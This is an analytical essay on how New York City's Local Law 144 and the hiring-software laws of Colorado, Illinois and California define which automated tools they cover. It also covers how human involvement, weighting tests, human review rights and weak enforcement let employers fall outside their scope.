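The New York City Administrative Code (2021) defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process whose score, classification or recommendation an employer uses "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, software can substantially assist a recruiter who still makes the decision, so a score that helps a recruiter choose 50 of 700 applications would seem to qualify easily.

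Under the final rule, software substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone, with no other factors
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

The rule also requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and their relative importance, which may exclude simple fixed rules.

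DCWP's first draft of this wording, published in September 2022, already had the tests of sole reliance and greatest weight, but it also covered software that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. The December draft (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2022) dropped "modify". DCWP said its changes to the definition ensured "greater focus".

Dropping "modify" took a common kind of software influence out of the rule. Suppose a recruiter reads a résumé, rates the candidate 7 out of 10, then sees a low software score and changes the rating to 5. The software has modified the recruiter's conclusion, so the first draft would probably have covered the tool. Under the final rule, the employer can say that the recruiter reconsidered and that the software overruled nobody. A reviewer with strong automation bias could therefore help keep a tool outside the law, because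 such a reviewer rarely reaches a conclusion that the software would need to overrule.

The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) advised that the definition appears to let employers use a tool without an audit in any situation other than the three listed. A court might decide that the rule is narrower than the statute allows, but Wright and colleagues note that the law gives job seekers no right to sue, so an applicant would struggle to bring the question before a judge.

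### A score that counts for 33%

Suppose an employer chooses whom to hire with this formula:

total = 0.33 × software score + 0.34 × interview + 0.33 × work sample

The employer considers three factors, gives the interview the most weight, and does not use the software to overrule anyone, so the score falls outside the rule by one percentage point. If the employer swapped the weights of the score and the interview, it would need an audit.

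The formula applies only to candidates who reached an interview. In the hypothetical vacancy, 650 of the 700 scored applicants had already been rejected because of the software's ranking. They had no interview result or work sample, so the software's score effectively counted for 100% of their total.

Whether the rule covers the tool depends on which decision one examines. Under the rule, screening a candidate includes deciding whether they should advance, and the rule's example requires an audit of a tool that an employer uses only early in the process. The FAQ also applies the law to screening at any point. K.C. Halm, a lawyer whom Fleischer-Black interviewed for *NYC AI Audit Law*, argued that if software leaves only 30 résumés for people to review, the employer has arguably relied on the software alone. Under this reading, which is the better one, the formula takes the final choice outside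 the rule, but the employer still needs an audit because of the first cut.

An employer could get around the rule by adding a second criterion to the first round of screening and giving it as much weight as the score. The rule covers a score only if it weighs more than every other criterion.

| Decision | Basis | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to interview | Software score alone | Yes, on the better reading |
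| Whom to interview | Software score 50%, recruiter's rating 50% | Probably not |
| Whom to hire | Score 33%, interview 34%, work sample 33% | No |

In the second row, the recruiter's rating could come from a quick skim of each file. Suppose the software's scores range from 0 to 100, while the recruiter, who has little time to tell candidates apart, rates everyone between 60 and 70. Although the two criteria have equal weight in the formula, the software can change a candidate's total by up to 50 points and the recruiter by no more than 5, so the software determines almost the whole ranking. The rule does not specify whether "weighted" refers to the percentage in the formula or to the effect on the result.

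Many employers have no formula for weighing criteria. A recruiter who sees a score beside a résumé does not give it a percentage weight, so the employer must decide afterwards how much the score counted. The employer has an interest in deciding that something else counted at least as much.

### The dispute over the narrow rule

The research institute Data & Society objected to the second draft because it appeared to cover only tools that entirely or predominantly replace human judgement. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argues that most commercial tools sort and score applicants but leave the final decision to people. The institute suspected that the rule would leave most job seekers scored by software unprotected, contrary to what the council intended.

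In *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights organisation, explained that employers could avoid the law by using several automated tools and giving them all equal weight, so that none counts as an AEDT. CDT also showed that the weighting test could exempt a tool that accounts for 40% of a decision, if another factor accounts for 40% or slightly more, yet cover a tool that accounts for 15%, if every other factor counts for less. It proposed leaving "substantially" undefined or covering any output that is "an important or significant factor", but DCWP kept the weighting test.

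Employers and vendors had reasons to want a narrow law. In a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022) page, NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, said it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year and needed data analytics to process them. That is about 29 applications per post, and reading each one for five minutes would take roughly 30,700 hours in total. The group also feared that the ten-day notice period would delay urgent hiring. Another commenter warned that the definition of automated employment decision tools could cover many tools not usually considered AI, and wanted the city to remove "data analytics" and "statistical modelling" from it.

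The FAQ largely resolves the concern about delay by allowing an employer to post one general notice on its careers page, wait ten business days, and then use the tool for every later vacancy. But applicants have to find the page, which is why CDT had objected to website notices.

Publishing an audit can also be risky for an employer whose tool is fair. The Hartford, an insurer, audited two jobs with 140 and 136 applications. According to its report, such small samples could make the ratios "volatile or meaningless". Lawyers told Fleischer-Black that litigators could exploit published figures. A narrower definition exposes fewer employers to this risk.

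A comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page argues that traditional hiring is worse. A recruiter may reject a CV on instinct after a ten-second glance, and nobody audits that decision. The comparison is fair, but it is a better argument for auditing the results of the whole hiring process than for exempting software whenever a recruiter's glance carries as much weight as the software's output.

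### Null compliance

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested how much employers had disclosed under the law. They had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because employers that comply and employers that don't can have websites that look the same. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an AEDT. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may also have carried out an audit and withheld the results, or posted them where the students did not look. Notices may be missing from a website because employers can legally send them by email or post instead.

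The researchers call this "null compliance," meaning that the public cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law because it cannot tell whether the law applies. Two employers can use the same software but have different duties because they give its output different weight. An outsider would need to know how each employer makes decisions, but the law does not require employers to publish this or explain why they consider a tool exempt. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires a provider that claims an exemption to at least register the system.

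The discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues report in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the audits Wright's team collected exceeded 0.8. Most hiring tools may select groups at similar rates, but employers with good results also have more reason to publish, and an employer that dislikes its results can change how it uses the tool and stop publishing. The penalty for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, according to Wright and colleagues, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

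Gerchick's team then collected every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The lead author works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on the issue, but the team published its data and code so others can check the results.

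The team concluded that the audits were inadequate tests for bias. The audits combined data in ways that readers could not follow, sometimes used test data in place of real applicants, and relied on measures that did not match how employers use the tools. Many also lacked data on applicants' race or sex. The researchers showed that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule, depending on how the applicants with missing data had fared.

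An example in the city's rule shows how this could happen. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The audit leaves out another 250 people because their race or sex is unknown. If 50 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall to 0.75.

### Clients who dropped their audits

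Professional advisers have explained more directly why so few audits appeared. Fleischer-Black, writing in the *Cybersecurity Law Report* in September 2023, found only five companies with public results. Paul White, who audits employers' practices, told him that several clients had put their audits aside after the final rule changed the definition, because they said they had "enough substantial human involvement". James Sherer, a lawyer, had heard similar explanations from organisations that did not consider their tools "sufficiently determinative".

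Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, thought many companies could reasonably say that their tools help them handle more applications without outweighing other factors. He also acknowledged that recruiters often will not manually review all of the lowest-ranked applications. The ICO's findings in the UK suggest that both statements could be true of the same employer.

Some companies also discussed avoiding publication by not using AI tools for jobs in New York, although Kumarasamy did not know whether any did so. Others may have interpreted "publish" as giving the results to candidates and not to the public. That interpretation is hard to defend under the final rule, which requires the summary to be publicly available on the employer's website.

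These accounts show that the definition changed what some employers did. White's clients stopped preparing audits, citing human involvement. But the accounts come from a handful of advisers describing unnamed clients, so they cannot establish how many employers left the law's scope or whether they were right to.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received only two about AEDTs in that period, according to Hoodline (2026).

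Part of the problem was that complaints did not reach the agency. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's general helpline. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP because the helpline misrouted them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

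Better call handling would help only applicants who suspect a violation. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt sends no notice, so its applicants may never learn that software scored them. According to the FAQ, a complaint should also include the tool's name and type, but Fleischer-Black points out that the law does not require employers to name it.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about auditors' independence, the data they used and where employers had posted the results. The problems were only potential and one company may have had several, so 17 is not necessarily the number of companies that broke the law.

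The choice of companies matters more than the difference between the two counts. Timko and Schmidt explain that DCWP took the 32 companies from lists, compiled at Cornell University and the ACLU, of employers that had already published audits. All of them had therefore at least acted as if the law applied to them. The review could find badly conducted audits, but not employers that had wrongly decided they did not need one.

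DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Given how the law works, there would be little such evidence unless the agency looked for it. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and use interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that prepares the bias audits the law requires and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Their account of the findings largely matches DLA Piper's, however.

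In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the head of DCWP at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from 17 November, reports that the agency now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In a speech described in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws.

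The agency has other priorities besides hiring, including personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscription cancellations, according to WilmerHale. It is not yet clear whether the agency will investigate employers that have declared themselves exempt. To do so, it would have to ask them how they use their tools, because this cannot be determined from their websites.

New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. Hoodline reports that a separate bill would create an office to receive complaints about AI, inform the public and recommend enforcement. Neither measure would by itself change which tools need an audit.

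The weighting test appears to be unchanged. One website claims that the city amended the definition in June 2026, but the city's rules site still showed the 2023 rule in July, and DCWP's page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, mentioned no amendment in August. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, published on 25 August 2026, also describes the law without mentioning one. An employer that gives a software score 33% of the weight and an interview 34% can therefore still argue that it needs no audit, though a more active DCWP could now ask how it chose whom to interview.

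## Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado has passed two AI laws that would cover a software score that counts for 33% of a hiring decision. In New York City, the same score can fall outside the law if an interview counts for 34%. Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first law, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The second, Senate Bill 26-189, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Both laws let a rejected applicant ask for human review of the decision, but each has a condition that an employer could use to refuse.

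### The "substantial factor" test of 2024

The 2024 law covered AI systems that made a consequential decision, such as whether to hire someone, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome, even if the interview and every other criterion carried more weight and a recruiter made the final choice. The ranking in the invented vacancy would have qualified because it determined which 50 files the recruiter opened.

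An employer using such a system would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from using AI. The law would also have required a risk-management programme, regular impact assessments and a report to the attorney general if the employer discovered discrimination. Rejected applicants would have been told the main reasons for the decision, and could have corrected wrong data and appealed.

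### Human review "if technically feasible"

The appeal had to allow for human review "if technically feasible", but the law did not define that phrase. In practice, the employer would have judged feasibility first, because it ran the software and received the appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so an applicant who disagreed could complain but not sue under it.

An employer whose software had no function for reopening or overriding a rejection could have argued that human review was not technically feasible. If that argument had succeeded, vendors would have had a reason to leave the function out, and the most heavily automated employers would have had the fewest obligations to applicants.

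A court would probably have rejected this excuse. The legal test was whether a person could review the decision, and a recruiter can read a résumé and reverse a rejection by email whatever the software allows. The employer had also chosen the software. The excuse would have been more plausible for software that scored how applicants played a computer game and then deleted the recording, because a person would have had nothing left to assess.

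Cost would also have been a poor excuse for not reading the 650 lower-ranked applications, because doing so would have been expensive but technically feasible. The law's greater weakness was that it did not define human review. A recruiter could have looked at the score again, confirmed the rejection, and claimed that this was a review.

### How the first law fell

The 2024 law was originally due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026.

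In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, citing Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them.

The replacement began as a draft bill in March, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, describes it as a move from prescriptive governance requirements to disclosure and transparency. In April xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and a court order paused enforcement. The lawsuit came too late to have prompted the draft, though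 it may have made legislators more eager to finish. Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect.

The new law has no duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) adds that employers no longer have to have a risk-management policy, complete impact assessments, or report discrimination risks to the attorney general.

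| | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems | Automated decision-making technology, whether or not it is AI |
| Role in the decision | Assists, and could alter the outcome | More than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessments | Left to existing discrimination law |
| Human review after rejection | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
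| Definition of that review | None | Covers authority, evidence, training, information and independence |

### What "materially influence" covers

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), defined as technology that processes personal data and computes an output for use in a decision about an individual. The law applies when an ADMT output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending or classifying. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

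A score with a weight of 33% should easily meet Colorado's test for coverage. If two candidates do equally well in the interview and the work sample, a ten-point difference in their software scores changes their totals by 3.3 points and determines who gets the job. Employers would struggle to use the loophole that the Center for Democracy & Technology identified in New York, where several tools of equal weight might all escape the law. To do the same in Colorado, an employer would have to divide the decision among so many tools that each became trivial.

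The new threshold is therefore much lower than New York's, but it is less clear whether it is lower than the 2024 law's. "Non-de minimis" is a weaker requirement than "substantial" in ordinary English, and the technology no longer has to be AI, so the law may cover some filters that apply fixed rules. But under the old definition an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome, and now it must actually affect it. A recruiter who reads every file and sees the scores could claim to have reached each conclusion without using them, and the attorney general's rules address that claim.

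The law protects job applicants who live in Colorado and people elsewhere whom an employer doing business in the state considers for work there. It covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so a delivery app that takes on couriers as independent contractors can probably use software to reject them without any duties under the law. The EU's Platform Work Directive would at least require the app to explain the system to them in advance.

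### Tools that organise information for a person

Senate Bill 26-189 excludes summarising tools in two places, and the wording differs.

The definition of ADMT exempts a tool that an individual uses "solely" for tasks such as summarising, translating or organising material for "human review of administrative processing". The definition of a consequential decision exempts summarising or organising information for a person to review, but only if the system makes no inference, such as a score or a recommendation, that materially influences the result.

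An employer that uses an AI summariser would prefer to rely on the exclusion in the definition of ADMT, because that exclusion does not expressly mention inferences. Suppose the software condenses each résumé to five lines and describes one applicant as having "limited management experience". The recruiter reads only the summaries and rejects that applicant. The employer could say that the tool only summarised information and that a person made the decision.

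This argument has two weaknesses. A tool that judges how much management experience someone has does more than "solely" summarise, and "administrative processing" suggests clerical work rather than choosing whom to interview. A neutral summary is harder to bring within the law. If the software copies job titles and dates into a template but leaves out a volunteer role that would have changed the recruiter's mind, it has affected the outcome without producing an obvious inference. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are similarly unclear about neutral summaries.

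Databases are also exempt, as are spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. A separate exclusion covers "search", advertising, marketing and content moderation. The rest of the list suggests that legislators meant consumer services such as web search, but an employer could try to apply the exclusion to a recruiter who searches a résumé database and rejects everyone the search does not return. The advertising exclusion is clearer, and exempts the targeted job advertisements that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk.

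A separate exclusion covers general chatbots, but only if the provider's terms prohibit using them for consequential decisions and nobody has contracted, marketed, configured or intended them for that use. A recruiter who pastes 700 résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best 50 clearly intends to use it for a hiring decision, so the exclusion should not apply, even if the recruiter is breaking the provider's terms.

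### The definition of meaningful human review

The GDPR and UK legislation leave regulators and courts to decide what proper human involvement requires. Senate Bill 26-189 includes a definition, and California has its own in its privacy rules.

The reviewer must be an individual designated by the employer, with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The definition does not bar the employer from designating the recruiter who made the original decision, and that recruiter may be reluctant to admit a mistake.

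The reviewer must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The law does not define primary evidence, but in hiring it most naturally means the résumé, the applicant's answers and any work sample. A software score is at best a conclusion drawn from that evidence, so confirming a rejection after looking only at the ranking would not meet this part of the definition. Because the evidence must be "available", the reviewer probably does not have to interview the applicant or call former employers.

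The reviewer must also have training in how to conduct the review. The statute sets no syllabus or minimum number of hours.

The most unusual requirement is that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". The EU's AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of automation bias. Colorado goes further because a reviewer who knows about the bias but still follows the score by default has not conducted a meaningful review.

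The meaning of "defaulting" is open to argument. The term clearly covers a reviewer who copies the software's answer. It should also cover one who treats a score of 38 as correct unless the résumé contains something remarkable, because that reviewer starts from the score. But frequent agreement with the software does not prove that a reviewer defaulted to it. Assessing applications before seeing the scores would again be good evidence of a reviewer's independence, though the statute does not require it.

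Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it. Barcelona Activa's analysts probably would not have had enough, because they could not see their platform's matching logic. Vendors must supply instructions for human review where applicable, but need not disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets. If a vendor claimed that the principal factors were a trade secret, the employer might be unable to conduct a review that met the definition.

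The definition does not specify how long a review must take. Some minimum is implicit, since a reviewer with ten seconds per file could hardly consider the primary evidence, but the statute provides no basis for deciding whether two minutes is enough.

### Review after rejection, where "commercially reasonable"

This definition applies to review on request. Nobody has to read an application before the software rejects it. In the invented vacancy, the employer could keep rejecting the 650 lower-ranked applicants without opening their files, as long as it gave the required notices and offered a review afterwards.

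The employer must notify applicants before using the software, which it can do through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the software's role in plain language and explain how to request a review. The applicant can also obtain instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data, such as a wrongly extracted employment date, but the employer does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores.

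The new law grants the right to human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This is weaker than the 2024 law, which made review depend on whether it was possible, not on whether it was worth the expense.

If ten applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the work would take five hours, which few employers could call unreasonable. If all 650 applicants asked, it would take 325 hours, about two months for one recruiter, and the employer could argue that it could not reasonably review everyone. The right would therefore be weakest when many people used it, even though the employer caused the large number of requests by rejecting so many people without reading their applications.

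"To the extent" suggests that an employer must provide as much review as is reasonable and cannot refuse all requests just because reviewing everyone would cost too much. It might review 100 of the 650, but the statute has no rule for choosing them. It could instead shorten each review, but a review in which the recruiter skipped the résumé would not meet the definition.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft from August, proposed judging whether a review was reasonable by weighing the harm to the person, whether it could be reversed, the value of reviewing the evidence, the employer's size, the cost and the availability of qualified reviewers. An employer would have had to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable. The draft presumed that review was reasonable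 for severe and irreversible denials of a basic human need. The department, which the attorney general heads, gave examples of such denials that concerned housing, and a person rejected for one job among many would struggle to show equally severe harm.

Another example in the draft would have made review much less useful by letting the reviewer skip the underlying evidence. A shop's software refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer checks only that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. If an employer could do the same, it could answer a rejected applicant by confirming that the ranking model had worked normally. That would be hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence whenever it is available.

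A successful review may also come too late. If the employer rejects someone on 1 March and sends the notice on 31 March, and the applicant requests a review on 7 April, a 45-day deadline would run until 22 May. By then someone else may have started the job. The statute entitles the applicant to reconsideration but does not require the employer to keep the vacancy open. The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during the review "where possible", which might have meant keeping the applicant under consideration.

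### Enforcement and the 60-day cure

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties. An applicant whose employer ignores a request for review can complain but cannot sue under Senate Bill 26-189.

If the attorney general considers a violation curable, they must notify the employer and allow 60 days to cure it before bringing an action. An employer that had ignored ten requests could carry out ten reviews in that time. It would have spent the same five hours as an employer that complied from the start, and no time if nobody had complained. This gives employers little reason to set up a review process early.

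The attorney general does not have to offer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations, and ignoring ten requests might count as a repeated violation. The cure rule expires on 1 January 2030.

Money may be a tighter constraint. For budget year 2026–27, legislators gave the department $46,190, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is about two days of one person's work a week for a law that covers hiring, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public benefits.

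Colorado has one advantage over New York City, which received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Rejected applicants in Colorado should receive an individual notice that software influenced the decision, so more of them will know they have something to complain about. But as in New York, an employer that wrongly considers its tool exempt will send no notice.

Applicants can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and using software is no defence. The notices and compliance records may help them. Employers must keep these records for at least three years, compared with six months for logs under the EU's AI Act. In these cases, the court divides fault between the employer and the vendor. The Colorado General Assembly also voided contract terms that would shield either company from the cost of its own discrimination, but a vendor that met its disclosure duties can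 still rely on such terms if the employer misused its product.

### The attorney general's rules in December 2026

The attorney general had to adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing for 26 October.

Much of the argument was about when a recruiter's involvement should exempt a tool from the law. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains that regulators asked the public which of two competing tests to use. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the department to specify when human involvement prevents material influence (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*). The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy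 groups pressed for stronger rules.

According to Staney (2026), in the recruiter newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. Under Rule 6.2, software is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision. If a recruiter sees a candidate's match score before deciding, the employer therefore has to prove that the score did not materially influence the decision.

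The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. This includes evidence that the person:

- independently analysed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and expertise to do so

Decisions that went against the software's output also count as evidence. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

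These rules again make the law's scope depend partly on human involvement. An employer that can prove real human review may avoid the duties to notify applicants and review rejections. Employers can avoid New York's rule in a similar way, but they can do so by assigning percentages to different factors. Colorado requires them to show what the person did, which is close to what the Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded of Uber. The Colorado rules also require that the reviewer have enough time, which the statute's definition of meaningful human review does not, but this requirement applies only to employers seeking to rebut the presumption.

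In the hypothetical vacancy, good notes on the 50 applications the recruiter read might rebut the presumption for those applicants, but they would not do so for the 650 rejected in bulk. Because disagreement with the software counts in the employer's favour, it could try to improve its record by advancing five low-scoring candidates at random. But that would not show that anyone had analysed the other 645 applications.

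Hiding the scores from recruiters might not avoid the law either. If the employer still used the ranking to decide which files recruiters opened, the output would have constrained the decision and could meet the statutory definition without any presumption. Hiding both the scores and the ranking until recruiters had assessed every file would be a much better defence and would also reduce automation bias.

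The rules require employers that remain covered to confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45. AI "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer cannot use a chatbot to summarise the résumé. Employers must answer a request for more information about the software within 15 days.

Businesses consider parts of the rules excessive. In October, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued that the presumption should follow the statute more closely and asked for at least a year to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw points out that this policy does not bind future decisions. An employer whose recruiters mistakenly believe they review every applicant might be a low priority under that policy.

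The new law's start date is more certain than the date enforcement will begin. The signed text does not make the start date conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it that way. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) also treats 1 January as the compliance date. According to Staney, the order in xAI's case suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) also reports a suspension but notes that xAI had challenged the predecessor law. It is therefore uncertain how far the order protects employers under the new law, and an employer that relied on it could have as little as two weeks' warning before enforcement began.

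## Hiring rules in Illinois and California

In both Illinois and California, employers can avoid some hiring rules by involving a person, but not others. In Illinois, involving a recruiter can free an employer from having to report the race of applicants whom AI assessed on video, but the employer is still subject to a ban on discriminatory AI. In California, involving a recruiter can exempt an employer from the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, but the state's civil rights rules still apply.

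### The Illinois video interview law

Illinois was the first state to regulate AI in any kind of employment decision, according to *Current Regulations on AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). It passed the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act in 2019, and the law took effect in January 2020. The law covers employers that ask applicants to record interviews and use AI to analyse the recordings.

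Before the interview, the employer must tell the applicant that it may use AI, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get the applicant's consent. *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (Justia, 2023) also limits who the employer may share the video with. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same.

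These duties apply even if a recruiter watches every video. But the law does not require employers to offer another kind of interview to applicants who refuse consent, so refusing may end their application.

### How one glance can end the reporting duty

Under a later amendment, the Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data*, a section of the Act, requires some employers to report every year the race and ethnicity of the applicants they invited to an in-person interview, those they did not invite, and those they hired. This duty applies only to an employer that "relies solely" on AI analysis of a video interview to choose whom to invite.

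Suppose 200 applicants record interviews and the software recommends 40 of them. If the employer's system invites those 40 automatically, the employer has relied solely on the AI and must report. If a recruiter instead looks at the list for a minute and approves all 40 names, the software has still determined who gets an interview, but the employer can say it also relied on the recruiter. The Act does not define "solely" or require the recruiter's involvement to be meaningful.

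The duty applies to employers that rely solely on the analysis of a video interview. An employer that combined the video score with a résumé score from another program could therefore argue that the duty doesn't apply, even if no recruiter was involved.

A court might dismiss the recruiter's glance as symbolic, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber's review, but the question seems unlikely to reach a court. Before the governor signed the original bill, the law firm Hunton noted in *Illinois Seeks to Impose Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the bill did not provide for regulatory enforcement or damages. The bill also did not define artificial intelligence.

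Each year, the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity must analyse the data employers report under the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act and tell the governor and legislators whether the data reveal racial bias. No employer reported any data between November 2022 and November 2024, according to the Commission on Government Forecasting and Accountability's *Abstracts of State Reports* (2025), so the department had none to analyse in its *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025).

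The employers that used this kind of software may all have involved a person properly. Or some may not have known about the duty, and others may have thought a glance at the list was enough. The state cannot tell these cases apart, much as researchers in New York City could not tell exempt employers from those breaking the law.

### The Illinois ban on discriminatory AI

House Bill 3773 amended the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's general discrimination law, effective 1 January 2026. An employer now breaks the Act if its use of AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment*. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Many American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, so a model that favours certain zip codes can favour one race without any data on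 race. Employers must also give notice when they use AI in employment decisions.

The ban depends on the AI's effect, regardless of who makes the final decision. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", as quoted in *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026). A recommendation normally leaves the decision to someone else, so an employer can't escape the ban by pointing out that the recruiter was free to ignore the recommendation.

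If the invented vacancy were in Illinois, the recruiter's involvement would not help the employer much, because the recruiter opened only the highest-scoring files. The software's ranking would be the obvious cause of the gap between men and women. If the recruiter had read all 700 files, discrimination could be harder to prove, but the Act would still apply.

The Act bans discrimination against "employees", although it lists recruitment and hiring among the decisions it covers. A court would probably conclude that it protects applicants too, since the references to recruitment and hiring would otherwise have little purpose.

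The Act still gives Illinois applicants no right to opt out of the software, have a person read their application, or find out why they ranked 400th. If the ranking treated all protected groups fairly and the employer had given notice that it used AI, the employer could reject the 650 lower-ranked applicants without anyone opening their files.

### Withdrawn rules on notice

The Act does not specify what a notice must contain or how employers should deliver it. An early draft of the state's rules would have required notice whenever AI influenced or facilitated an employment decision, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *Illinois Draft AI Notice Regulations* (2025). Showing a recruiter a score beside a résumé would probably have triggered that requirement.

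Illinois proposed rules on 15 May 2026. The Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) invited comments until 29 June and announced a hearing for 10 June. The department then cancelled the hearing and withdrew the proposal, as the law firm Seyfarth reported on 8 June in *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). Employers must still give notice, but there are no official rules on how to do it. The statute requires the department to adopt rules, so it will presumably have to propose them again.

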